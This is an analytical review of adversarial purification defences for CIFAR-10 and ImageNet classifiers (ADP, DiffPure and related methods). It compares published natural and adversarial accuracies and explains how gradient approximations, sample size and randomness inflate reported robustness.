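Yoon and colleagues tested their purifier, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), on a CIFAR-10 classifier and also reported the classifier's accuracy without it, so their paper gives all three accuracies for a single defence. Two other groups later attacked ADP with better gradients and measured a much lower adversarial accuracy, although natural accuracy hardly changed.

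### How the purifier works

ADP relies on a score network. The score of an image is the direction in which a small change raises the image's probability fastest, so following it leads towards a more natural-looking picture. To train the network, the researchers add random noise to ordinary pictures and teach the network to point back to the originals. For noise with standard deviation σ, training minimises

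$$\lVert \tilde{x} + \sigma^2 s(\tilde{x}) - x \rVert^2$$

where x is the original picture, x̃ the noisy copy and s(x̃) the network's output. If the noise has raised a colour value from 100 to 140, the ideal output for that value, multiplied by σ², is −40. The training uses no adversarial examples.

To classify an image, the system goes through these steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image, and clip the results to the valid range.
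2. Compute the score and move the image a short way in that direction.
3. Repeat step 2 until the score is close to zero or the program reaches its step limit.
4. Run the classifier on the result and record the probability of each class.
5. Do all of this ten times with fresh noise, average the probabilities, and return the class with the highest average.

"Adaptive" refers to the length of the steps. The program makes a tiny trial move, measures how much the score changes, and takes a shorter step where the score changes quickly. Earlier purifiers of this type typically needed more than 1,000 steps per image. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) reports that ADP needs eight or fewer.

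The default σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 64 levels, which is eight times the usual attack budget. Yoon and colleagues argue that noise this large masks the attacker's perturbation. It also makes the image resemble the noisy pictures the score network was trained on. But the noise destroys real detail too, so a single run may give the wrong label. Suppose three runs on a picture of a cat give "cat" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest going to "dog". The second run alone would return "dog", but averaging all three gives "cat" a probability of 0.53. In the researchers' tests, accuracy under attack rose until about ten runs and then levelled off.

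### One classifier and two attackers

The classifier is a WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training. Yoon and colleagues attacked it in two main ways, both with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. One sentence in the paper gives the norm as ℓ2, but the tables have ℓ∞. The first attack runs PGD on the classifier alone and ignores the purifier. The second is BPDA with EOT, which takes 40 steps and averages the gradient over 15 noise draws at each step.

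| System | Unaltered pictures | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.80% | 0.00% | not applicable |
| ADP, σ = 0.1 | 93.09% | 85.45% | 41.06% |
| ADP, σ = 0.25 | 86.14% | 80.24% | 70.01% |

With σ = 0.25, ADP lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by 9.66 points, from an original accuracy of 95.80% to a natural accuracy of 86.14%. Accuracy falls 5.90 points below natural accuracy when the attacker ignores the purifier, and 16.13 points below it when the attacker uses BPDA with EOT.

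The paper reports these numbers in separate tables. The table of attacks that ignore the purifier includes the undefended classifier and lists 86.14% as "standard" accuracy. The table of adaptive attacks lists the same 86.14% as "natural" accuracy but omits the undefended classifier, so a reader who sees only that table can't calculate the 9.66-point difference. A reader who thinks the two names refer to different quantities may not realise that the tables can be combined.

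The 0.00% confirms that PGD works against the bare classifier, but not that BPDA works against the purifier. Yoon and colleagues also tried other attacks on the whole system. Raising the number of BPDA steps from 40 to 100 lowered accuracy only to 69.71%. Two "joint" attacks, designed to fool the classifier while keeping the purifier from changing the image much, left accuracy at 70.61% and 78.39%, so neither improved on plain BPDA. Averaging over more draws strengthened the attack a little, with accuracy falling from 76.46% with one draw per step to 70.01% with 15 and 67.60% with 50. Accuracy was still falling at 50 draws, so the 70.01% was somewhat too high even for this type of attack.

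The paper reports two sets of accuracies against an attacker who ignores the purifier and runs PGD on the classifier alone. The main table gives 80.24% for σ = 0.25 and 85.45% for σ = 0.1, while an appendix gives 83.93% and 87.13%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. This attack lowers the default system's accuracy by 5.90 points according to the main table, or 2.21 according to the appendix.

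### Choosing the noise level

The same appendix shows what each noise level costs and gains:

| σ | Natural accuracy | PGD on the classifier alone | BPDA with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.35% | 66.94% | 6.08% |
| 0.10 | 93.09% | 87.13% | 41.06% |
| 0.15 | 90.36% | 86.34% | 57.73% |
| 0.20 | 86.80% | 85.74% | 67.36% |
| 0.25 | 86.14% | 83.93% | 70.01% |
| 0.30 | 80.98% | 78.89% | 69.06% |
| 0.40 | 77.41% | 75.80% | 69.67% |

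A designer who tested only with the weaker attack would choose σ = 0.1, which gives the highest accuracy under that attack and lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by just 2.71 points. Under BPDA with EOT, that system gets only 41.06% right. Raising σ above 0.25 lowers natural accuracy without raising adversarial accuracy. Yoon and colleagues chose 0.25 by a rule based on typical distances between pictures, without using any attack results, and it also gives the highest accuracy under BPDA with EOT.

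They also tested ADP without noise. Natural accuracy was then 90.60%, a drop of 5.20 points. This is a larger drop than with σ = 0.1, but the steps were also different. The adaptive step lengths didn't work well without noise, so the researchers tuned the steps by hand.

The noise lowered accuracy under BPDA but raised it under a black-box attack called SPSA. Under BPDA, the version without noise scored 76.87%, almost 7 points above the default system. SPSA estimates the gradient from the system's outputs alone. It adds a small random pattern to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the original, and compares the two losses. If adding the pattern gives the higher loss, the attack moves the image in that direction, and it averages over many patterns to reduce the error. With 1,280 queries, SPSA cut the accuracy of the version without noise to 47.6%, 29 points lower than BPDA did, which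 is a symptom of misleading gradients.

The default system's accuracy under the SPSA attack was 80.80%. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the noise protects against SPSA. But SPSA compares the losses from two outputs, and the system draws fresh noise for each, so the losses can differ even if the two images are identical. The noise may therefore have spoiled SPSA's estimates without making the images any harder to attack.

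The appendix also describes a version that first measures the size of the score and adds only a fifth of the usual noise if it is below a threshold, because attacked images usually have larger scores than ordinary ones. Natural accuracy rose to 95.74%, 0.06 points below original accuracy, while accuracy under BPDA with EOT stayed at 69.85%. The researchers give no result for this version under the joint attacks, which they found could keep the score small. An attacker who kept the score below the threshold would face σ = 0.05, and at that noise level accuracy under BPDA with EOT was only 6.08%. The 95.74% is also higher than the 93.35% in the table for σ = 0.05, even though this version is supposed to add at least that much noise, so the two tests must have differed in some other way.

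### From 70% to 33%

Lee and Kim attacked ADP again in 2023. ADP takes so few steps that they could compute the gradient through the whole purifier instead of approximating it with BPDA. Yoon and colleagues had listed a full-gradient attack among their attacks, but their result tables have no row for it against ADP.

| | Yoon, BPDA | Lee and Kim, BPDA | Lee and Kim, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the purifier | replaced | replaced | computed directly |
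| Attack steps | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| Noise draws per step | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Natural accuracy | 86.14% | 85.66% | 85.66% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 70.01% | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| Taken by the attacker | 16.13 points | 18.75 points | 52.18 points |

The dataset, norm, budget and classifier architecture stayed the same. Natural accuracy differed by only half a point, which suggests that Lee and Kim used the default noise level. When they repeated BPDA in their own set-up (the middle column), accuracy was 3 points below the original figure, so differences in pictures, classifier weights and attack settings explain little of the fall. Accuracy fell the remaining 33 points when they switched to direct gradients and doubled the number of steps. The extra steps probably contributed little, since going from 40 to 100 had lowered ADP's accuracy by only 0.3 points under BPDA. BPDA's approximation is poor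 for a purifier that first adds noise eight times as large as the attack budget.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) had reported almost the same result a year earlier, with 33.7% adversarial and 86.9% natural accuracy on 1,000 pictures. Without ADP, the classifier's adversarial accuracy was 0.0%, so the purifier still protected about a third of the pictures.

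AutoAttack would not have revealed the problem. Lee and Kim ran its version for randomised defences and measured 59.53% accuracy, 26 points higher than under PGD with EOT, the attack they recommend for purifiers of this type. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, ADP kept 73.32% under PGD with EOT. The loss is smaller partly because this budget allows a change of only about 2 levels if the attacker spreads it over the whole picture.

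If ADP's adversarial accuracy is 70.01%, it gives more correct answers overall than the undefended classifier once about 12% of inputs are attacks. With the new figure of 33.48%, that share rises to about 22%.

Both results are still cited. *Language Guided Adversarial Purification* (2023) lists ADP with the original 70.01%, while *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) uses Lee and Kim's 33.48% and 59.53%. Some later papers also use Lee and Kim's settings. For example, *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) uses 200 steps and 20 draws. *TARO* (2026), which reports 88.56% for a new purifier on a larger classifier, uses 20 draws but only 20 steps, with an approximate gradient. Its 88.56% and ADP's 33.48% are both labelled "PGD with EOT", but the attacks differed in strength.

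### When the undefended row is missing

Comparisons of defences often leave out the undefended classifier. The two key metrics in *NADD* (2026), another purification paper, are standard and robust accuracy. Lee and Kim's comparison of defences on CIFAR-10 also has no row for an undefended classifier.

Lee and Kim's comparison leaves out original accuracy, but RobustBench lists it for the classifier they used, an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, as 94.78% on the full test set. ADP's 85.66% is about 9.1 points lower, close to the 9.66-point drop in the original paper. But the 85.66% comes from 512 pictures, so it has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The ±0.51 that Lee and Kim print beside it covers only the variation between five runs on those same pictures.

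ADP lost much more accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the missing row makes this hard to see. In their main text, Yoon and colleagues report 39.72% adversarial accuracy for ADP under BPDA, compared with 28.88% for an adversarially trained network. Their appendix gives 79.86% original and 60.66% natural accuracy, so ADP lost 19 points on unaltered pictures. *Language Guided Adversarial Purification* reports 58.71% natural and 39.82% adversarial accuracy on the same dataset, but its table omits the undefended classifier's accuracy. That classifier was trained using Yoon and colleagues' procedure, so its original accuracy was probably near 80%, which would make the loss about 21 points.

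The undefended accuracy under attack can show that a defence does harm. Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, which steers each input towards a stable point before classification. Its adversarial accuracy was 57.76% with the designers' way of computing gradients and 49.28% with direct gradients. The second figure is lower than the 53.69% that the underlying classifier scored without SODEF, so the defence had made it less robust.

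*Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) clearly labels all three accuracies as "Clean (No Attack)", "Purified Clean" and "Adversarial Purified". However, the first comes from the entire ImageNet test set and the last from only 512 images, so part of any difference between them may be due to the sample.

### Fine-tuned classifiers

Some defences fine-tune the classifier as well as adding a purifier, so "the classifier without the defence" can mean either the original network or the fine-tuned one. *Language Guided Adversarial Purification* uses one program to caption the image and a diffusion model, guided by the caption, to purify it. On CIFAR-10, it also trains the classifier for 15 more passes on images from the diffusion model. Defences fine-tune the classifier this way because purified images differ slightly from photographs. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion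 Adversarial Defenses* (2025) argues that this mismatch can harm a classifier in ways that accuracy on unaltered pictures doesn't reveal.

Write f for the classifier before fine-tuning, f′ for the same classifier afterwards, g for the purifier and A for accuracy on unaltered pictures. The total cost of the defence then has two parts:

$$A(f) - A(f' \circ g) = \left[A(f) - A(f')\right] + \left[A(f') - A(f' \circ g)\right]$$

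The first bracket is the accuracy lost to fine-tuning, and the second is the accuracy lost to running the purifier. *Language Guided Adversarial Purification* reports 95.80% for the undefended network and 90.03% for the complete system, a total loss of 5.77 points. It does not report the accuracy of f′ alone, so the split between the two steps is unknown. If f′ scored 92%, fine-tuning would have lowered accuracy by 3.80 points and purification by another 1.97. If it scored 96%, fine-tuning would have raised accuracy by 0.20 points and purification would have lowered it by 5.97.

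The paper also doesn't give the accuracy of the purifier with the original classifier, f(g(x)), so a reader can't tell whether fine-tuning was worthwhile. Someone who wants to add the purifier to a classifier that they can't retrain needs that number. The paper also omits the accuracy of f′ under attack. The 0.00% for an ordinary network is the wrong baseline for judging what the purifier adds, because an attacker who knows the classifier in this system knows f′.

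Even the 95.80% may belong to a different network. The paper uses a CIFAR-10 classifier from RobustBench, where the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 94.78%. Its row for the undefended classifier is identical to Yoon and colleagues' row, so it was probably copied. With 94.78% as the baseline, the total drop in accuracy shrinks to 4.75 points. The natural accuracy of 90.03% is also uncertain, since another table in the paper has 90.30%, perhaps because two digits were swapped.

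The baseline is clearer for the paper's ImageNet results, because the paper mentions fine-tuning only for the WideResNet, and the ImageNet classifier is a ResNet-50. This classifier had 76.76% original accuracy, 69.09% natural accuracy with the purifier, and 45.31% accuracy under BPDA, the strongest attack in the table. The purifier therefore lowered accuracy by 7.67 points, and the attack lowered it by another 23.78. The 45.31% is probably too high, since the table has no result for BPDA with EOT. On CIFAR-10, adding EOT lowered the accuracy of the same kind of system from 62.63% to 44.96%.

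## DiffPure and its several published robust accuracies

Published adversarial accuracies for DiffPure, the diffusion purifier of Nie and colleagues, range from 45% to 81% on CIFAR-10, although every test used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Most of the spread comes from how each attacker computed the gradient. The tests also differed in the attack, the classifier and the number of images. DiffPure also uses random noise, so the same image can get different labels on different runs.

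### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns a picture into random noise. Time t runs from 0, the clean picture, to 1, pure noise. DiffPure goes only as far as a chosen time t* and then returns:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the received picture to take it to time t*.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the noise, remove part of it, add some fresh noise, and move back one small time step.
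3. Repeat step 2 until time 0.
4. Run the classifier on the result.

If x_a is the received picture and ε is standard Gaussian noise, step 1 computes

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$$

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. For CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ attack, t* is 0.1. With the usual noise schedule α is then about 0.90, so DiffPure multiplies the picture by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models normally scale colour values to run from −1 to 1, which makes this about 41 levels, or five times the attack budget.

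Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of attacked and clean pictures can only become more alike as the noise increases. The theorem concerns whole distributions, so it doesn't guarantee the right label for any one picture. The noise also erases the picture's content, which limits how large t* can be.

Each denoising step moves back by 0.001, so purifying one picture takes 100 runs of a large neural network. On one graphics processor, classifying a CIFAR-10 picture took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure and 10.56 seconds with it.

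### The 2022 result

Nie and colleagues measured natural accuracy on the whole test set and adversarial accuracy under adaptive attacks on a fixed random sample of 512 test pictures, because the attacks took a lot of computation. With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, DiffPure had 89.02% natural accuracy and 70.64% adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack. The best network of the same architecture adversarially trained without extra data had 87.50% natural accuracy and 65.24% adversarial accuracy.

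The main results table omits the undefended classifier. RobustBench lists 94.78% accuracy on unaltered pictures for an ordinarily trained network of this architecture, so DiffPure lowers that accuracy by about 5.8 points. An appendix lists the undefended classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack as 0.00%.

Nie and colleagues also tried weaker attacks on the same system:

| Attack | Adversarial accuracy |
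|---|---|
| AutoAttack on the classifier alone | 89.58% |
| Square Attack | 85.42% |
| APGD on the purifier alone | 85.04% |
| BPDA with EOT | 81.40% |
| APGD with EOT on the whole system | 75.91% |
| AutoAttack on the whole system | 70.64% |

The last row gives the lower of two accuracies, one from AutoAttack's standard version and one from its version for random defences. The random version leaves out FAB and Square Attack, and in a few cases the standard version lowered accuracy more, so the researchers ran both. They did not combine the two sets of results picture by picture.

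They took the result for Square Attack, which uses no gradients, as a sign that DiffPure does not hide its gradients. White-box attacks did beat this black-box attack, as they should when gradients are not hidden. But a white-box attack can do so even with a gradient much worse than the best available.

### Three ways to compute the gradient

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input picture. The chain rule gives it by working backwards through the purifier, one denoising step at a time:

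$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t+1}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}\cdot\frac{\partial x_t}{\partial x_{t+1}}$$

Here x_{t+1} is the picture before a denoising step and x_t is the picture after it. The derivative of each step depends on the network's internal values during that step. Ordinary backpropagation stores these values for every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 steps into 40 gigabytes.

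Testing DiffPure also takes a lot of computing time. An attack with 200 steps and 20 noise draws per step runs the purifier 4,000 times for each picture, which requires 400,000 runs of the diffusion network, not counting any backward computation. Lee and Kim estimate that a test backpropagating through only 30 runs of the network would take almost ten days on one A100 processor.

Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which stores none of the path. It starts from the purified picture and solves a second equation that retraces the path towards the noisy picture, updating the gradient along the way. The gradient would be exact if the steps were infinitely small, but with finite steps the retraced path can drift from the one the picture took.

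The researchers checked the adjoint method on a simple Gaussian example with a known gradient, where the error shrank with the step size. They also found that reducing the step size from 0.001 to 0.0001 barely changed DiffPure's adversarial accuracy. But the second check compares the adjoint method only with itself, so it would not reveal an error present at both step sizes.

Lee and Kim instead proposed a surrogate process, in which the attacker builds a shorter purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, and applies ordinary backpropagation to it. For DiffPure they used 20 steps rather than 100. The resulting gradient is exact for the short purifier and approximate for the real one. The finished adversarial examples are still tested on the real purifier.

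Gradient checkpointing differentiates the real purifier. The program runs all 100 steps but keeps only the picture after each one, which for CIFAR-10 is 3,072 numbers. It then works backwards, rerunning each step from its stored picture, computing that step's derivative and freeing the memory before going on to the next. This means running every step twice, but apart from rounding, the gradient is exact for the noise that the purifier drew. Kang, Song and Li (2023) say in *DiffAttack* that they were the first to use this technique against diffusion purifiers.

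### 74% with one gradient and 47% with another

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure with PGD and EOT, using 200 steps and 20 draws per step. DiffPure's adversarial accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used surrogate gradients. Shorter surrogates made the attack weaker, with accuracy at 50.12% for 10 steps and 62.93% for 4, but even the 4-step surrogate lowered accuracy more than the adjoint method did.

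This comparison changes both the gradient method and the number of steps, but another test in the same study changes only the gradient method. Lee and Kim replaced DiffPure's random denoising with a deterministic version that takes 10 steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Accuracy was 70.47% with adjoint gradients and 35.96% with exact ones. The defence and the attack were the same in both runs, so the difference of more than 34 points was due to errors in the adjoint method alone.

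Nie and colleagues had also tested a deterministic version of DiffPure, with steps ten times smaller, and their adjoint gradients reduced its robust accuracy to 39.86%, close to Lee and Kim's exact result. The adjoint method may therefore work tolerably on a finely divided deterministic path but badly on coarse or random ones.

The choice of attack also mattered. Even with surrogate gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure with a robust accuracy of 63.60%, nearly 17 points more than PGD with EOT. PGD had twice as many steps, which may explain some of the gap, and a point made by Kang and colleagues may explain more. When a defence is random, it can mislabel an image by chance, so an attack that stops at the first success may end with a perturbation that usually fails. AutoAttack stops working on an image once it has been misclassified, whereas *DiffAttack* keeps improving every perturbation until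 the end.

Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT for diffusion purifiers, with exact gradients if memory allows and surrogate gradients otherwise. They found a bigger drop for GDMP, a relative of DiffPure that purifies each picture four times. GDMP also guides the denoising to keep the result similar to the received picture, measuring similarity either by squared error or by SSIM, an index of visual structure. The last column uses surrogate gradients:

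| Guidance in GDMP | Natural accuracy | BPDA | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared error | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| SSIM | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

A designer who relied on BPDA would choose SSIM, which raises natural accuracy by 6 points and seems to lower robust accuracy by about 1 point. But under the stronger attack, SSIM removes nearly all the protection, presumably because keeping the output close to the received picture also keeps more of the attacker's perturbation.

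### The re-tests side by side

In *DiffAttack*, Kang and colleagues add a second loss for the attacker to maximise. The usual loss comes from the classifier, and its gradient can vanish on the way back through thousands of network layers. The second loss is computed at times along the diffusion path, and measures the distance between the noisy picture on the way to t* and the denoised picture at the same time on the way back. Increasing this distance makes the purifier reconstruct the picture badly, and this loss's gradient passes through less of the chain.

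Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, used the simpler combination of PGD, EOT and gradient checkpointing. The table gives the main results for DiffPure, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Test | Classifier | Attack | Gradient | Pictures | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | BPDA with EOT | replaced | 512 | 81.40% |
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack | adjoint | 512 | 70.64% |
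| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD with EOT | adjoint | 512 | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack | surrogate | 512 | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-28-10 | PGD with EOT | surrogate | 512 | 46.84% |
| Kang and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | *DiffAttack* | checkpointing | probably 64 or 128 | 46.88% |
| Nie and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | AutoAttack | adjoint | 512 | 71.29% |
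| Lee and Kim | WideResNet-70-16 | PGD with EOT | surrogate | 512 | 51.13% |
| Kang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | *DiffAttack* | checkpointing | probably 64 or 128 | 45.31% |
| Li and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | PGD with EOT | checkpointing | 512 | 45.83% |

The number of pictures for *DiffAttack* is inferred from its percentages. All six of its results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10, including those for other budgets, are multiples of 1/64 (46.88%, for example, is 30 out of 64). Some results for another purifier are multiples of 1/128. A test on 512 pictures would be very unlikely to produce only such numbers.

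Li and colleagues checked whether a longer attack would reduce robust accuracy further. Doubling the draws gave 45.64%, and doubling the steps gave 46.16%. Both results are within the run-to-run variation, so this attack had probably reached its limit, though a different attack might reduce accuracy more.

Later papers sometimes compare figures for the two classifiers as if they came from one. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) lists 70.64%, 46.84% and 45.83% as successive estimates for DiffPure, but the last is for the larger network. The list therefore suggests that exact gradients lowered the surrogate result by 1 point, when the difference on the larger network is 5.3 points.

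Lee and Kim report a natural accuracy of 90.07 ± 0.97% for DiffPure with WideResNet-28-10. Li and colleagues attribute the same numbers to Nie and colleagues' test with WideResNet-70-16, so someone probably copied the figure to the wrong network. Nie and colleagues' own result for WideResNet-28-10 is 89.02%.

The same two papers propose new purifiers, which scored better than DiffPure in the papers' own tests. Lee and Kim purify eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and report 90.16% natural and 55.82% adversarial accuracy on the smaller network. The adversarial figure is the lowest result from attacks with six different surrogates, and the highest was 62.73%. None of these attacks used the exact gradient, so 55.82% may still be too high.

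ADBM retrains the diffusion model to recover the clean originals from noisy attacked pictures. In a test with five denoising steps, it had a natural accuracy of 91.9% and an adversarial accuracy of 47.7%, compared with 92.5% and 42.2% for DiffPure.

### Purifiers in front of robust classifiers

An ordinary classifier has 0% accuracy under attack, so any purifier that raises this to 47% looks useful. Improving a classifier that already has some robustness is a harder test, and SODEF failed it. SODEF appeared to raise robust accuracy by 4.1 points when the attack used adjoint gradients, but lowered it by 4.4 points when the attack used exact gradients.

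The same thing happened with diffusion purification. Nie and colleagues had reported that placing DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained network made the network more robust. Lee and Kim repeated the experiment with direct gradients and a purifier of five denoising steps:

| Classifier | No purifier | Noise up to step 100 | Noise up to step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.32% | 54.02% | 51.52% |
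| Gowal and colleagues | 69.03% | 58.24% | 52.97% |

The purifier lowered adversarial accuracy in all four cases, by nearly 11 points for the stronger network at the lighter setting, probably because it changed the images in ways that were absent from the network's training data. The 58.24% figure would look like a success for purification if the first column were left out.

### What ±0.39 leaves out

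Nie and colleagues report an adversarial accuracy of 70.64 ± 0.39%, where 0.39 points is two of the 512 pictures they tested. They do not define the ±, but every run used the same pictures, so it can only reflect variation between runs, such as the purifier's random noise.

The choice of pictures is a larger source of error. If a system classifies a share p of all pictures correctly, the standard error on a random sample of n pictures is

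$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7064 \times 0.2936}{512}} \approx 0.020$$

A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, or 3.9 points, from 66.7% to 74.6%. This margin is ten times the printed ±0.39. The natural accuracy of 89.02% comes from 10,000 pictures, so its interval is only ±0.6 points.

Nie and colleagues tested how representative their sample was by running AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks and comparing the results with RobustBench. Of the 11 CIFAR-10 networks in the ℓ∞ comparison, 10 scored higher on the sample than on the full test set. The average difference was 1.2 points and the largest was 3.01. The sample was therefore slightly easier, which probably raised DiffPure's score too. The researchers concluded that the ranking of the methods stayed the same. This held among networks with the same architecture and the same use of extra data,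 but two pairs from different groups changed places. On the full test set, for example, a WideResNet-28-10 that Wu and colleagues trained with extra data scored 0.71 points lower than one that Rebuffi and colleagues trained without it, but on the sample it scored 0.39 points higher.

Under AutoAttack aimed at the classifier alone, DiffPure's accuracy on 512 pictures was 89.58%, higher than its natural accuracy of 89.02% on the full 10,000. The most likely explanation is that the 512 pictures were easier. The difference between natural and adversarial accuracy is a clean measure of the attacker's effect only if both come from the same pictures. Nie and colleagues could have measured natural accuracy on the 512 as well with little extra work.

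Sampling error is too small to explain the main finding about gradients. Accuracy fell 23.8 points, from 70.64% to 46.84%, whereas two independent samples of 512 would differ by about 6 points at most through chance, at the 95% level. However, the 5.3-point difference between surrogate and exact gradients on the larger network could be due to chance if the two groups drew different samples. The close agreement between 46.84% and 46.88% is also partly luck, because a sample of 128 pictures has an interval of ±8.6 points and a sample of 64 has one of ±12.2.

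A comparison of two defences is more precise when both are tested on the same pictures, because a hard picture counts against both. DiffPure beat the best comparable adversarially trained network by 5.4 points, or about 28 pictures. Treating the two results as independent gives an interval of ±5.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. Suppose DiffPure alone was right on 64 pictures, the other network alone was right on 36, and both were right or both wrong on the rest. The interval would then shrink to ±3.8 points, and the range around the lead would exclude zero. Published totals don't include these counts, so readers can't do this calculation.

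### Counting labels that change between runs

A random defence labels each attacked picture correctly with some probability q on a single run. Kang and colleagues describe each answer as a draw from a Bernoulli distribution, like the toss of a weighted coin. A tester can turn these probabilities into one accuracy in several ways.

Suppose system A labels each attacked picture correctly with probability 0.8, while system B is always right on 80% of the pictures and always wrong on the rest.

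| Rule for counting a picture as right | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single run | 80% | 80% |
| Right on most of 11 runs | 98.8% | 80% |
| Right on all of 10 runs | 10.7% | 80% |
| Right on at least 1 of 10 runs | almost 100% | 80% |

A single run per picture gives the average of the q values, plus some random variation. Repeating the whole test and averaging the totals removes the variation but doesn't change the expected value. The other rules can give very different results, which can't be calculated from the single-run figure. With an accuracy of 46.84%, DiffPure could be right on all ten runs for anywhere from almost none of the pictures to 46.84% of them.

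The requirement to be right every time suits a system that lets people try again. If an attacked picture has a 20% chance of fooling the purifier on each try, and each try draws fresh noise, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

An attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture past an upload filter can submit the same file repeatedly. A single-run figure is a better forecast when the attacker gets only one chance, as with a road sign that a car passes once. Athalye and colleagues applied the most lenient rule, in the last row, to the random resizing defence.

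The tester has to apply the same rule to natural accuracy. If an unaltered picture gets the right label on 95% of runs, it will get the right label on all of ten runs only 60% of the time. A tester who used one run for unaltered pictures and ten for attacked ones would blame the attack for errors caused by the purifier's own noise.

Voting changes the defence as well as the measurement. The system purifies each picture several times and returns the most common label or, like Adaptive Denoising Purification, averages the class probabilities. This improves accuracy on pictures whose correct label is already the most likely one and reduces it on the others. With two possible labels, a majority vote over 11 runs raises a 0.8 chance of being right to 0.99 but lowers a 0.4 chance to 0.25. Most unaltered pictures are of the first kind, which fits Lee and Kim's finding that combining several runs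 improved natural accuracy and left adversarial accuracy about the same. With noise up to step 200, combining 40 runs raised natural accuracy by 8.17 points.

An attacker who knows about the vote will look for a perturbation that succeeds on more than half of the draws, so testing the single-run system doesn't measure the voting system's robustness.

### Fixing the noise

Nie and colleagues credited much of DiffPure's robustness to randomness. When they made the denoising deterministic, adversarial accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, while natural accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%. Using exact gradients, Li and colleagues found a much smaller difference, with 45.83% for random denoising and 41.21% for a deterministic sampler. Most of the original 31-point drop apparently came from the attacker's poor gradients on the random version. Both versions still begin by adding random noise, so neither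 test measures robustness with all the randomness removed.

Liu and Wei studied that case by fixing every random number that the purifier uses. They divide measured robustness into two parts:

$$\text{measured robustness} = \text{robustness with the noise fixed} + \text{remainder due to randomness}$$

They found that the noise influences the purified picture far more than the attacker does. When they varied the noise and kept the input the same, the purifier's changes had a correlation of only 0.22 with each other. When they fixed the noise and varied the input slightly, the correlation was 0.93. By their measure, the noise accounts for about 170 times as much of the variation in the output as small changes to the input do.

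DiffPure still gives some protection when its noise is fixed. It shrank a spread of inputs around a picture from a radius of about 1.00 to 0.24, and Liu and Wei found that the amount of shrinking predicts how much robustness remains. They also cite a test by a different group, Liu et al., in which DiffPure's adversarial accuracy was 16.8% in a "deterministic white-box" setting that controls the randomness.

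Liu and Wei regard the remainder as gradient masking that EOT cannot remove. Averaging may fail if, for example, the purifier has two equally likely noise patterns, and raising one colour value fools the system under the first pattern while lowering it fools the system under the second. The two gradients cancel, so the averaged attack stays where it is, although an attacker who knew the pattern would succeed every time.

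But an attacker who doesn't know the pattern cannot do better than 50% in this example, whatever gradients are available. The remainder is then real protection, provided that the system draws its noise in secret after receiving the picture. When the attacker doesn't know the draw, as in the threat model of Athalye and colleagues, the relevant quantity is the probability of a right label under the worst single perturbation. Writing ξ for the noise, it can't be lower than the robust accuracy with the noise known:

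$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\left[\min_{\delta \in S}\mathbf{1}[f(g_\xi(x+\delta)) = y]\right] \le \min_{\delta \in S}\,\mathbb{P}_\xi\left[f(g_\xi(x+\delta)) = y\right]$$

On the left side, the attacker chooses a new perturbation for each noise pattern, while on the right side the attacker must use the same one for all of them. In the example, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1/2.

For DiffPure, neither side is known exactly. The 46.84% is an upper bound on the right side, apart from sampling error, because a better attack on the random system could lower it. The 16.8% is an upper bound on the left side, so it isn't a lower bound on the random system's accuracy. It does apply directly to a system whose owner fixes the random seed so that the same picture always gets the same label. Fixing the seed stops an attacker from gaining by resubmitting one file, but anyone who learns the seed is attacking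 a deterministic system.

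## Purifier strength, shifted images and natural accuracy

Measuring natural accuracy requires no attack, so a tester doesn't have to decide which gradient or how many noise draws an attacker should use. But the result depends on the purifier's strength setting and on the test pictures, and neither can be inferred from a single percentage.

### What stronger purification removes

In DiffPure, t* sets the purification strength, and a larger t* adds more noise. As t* increases, the noise obscures the attacker's perturbation first, because it is small, then fine texture, and eventually the shapes that distinguish a cat from a dog. The diffusion model replaces the lost detail with plausible detail, which may belong to another class.

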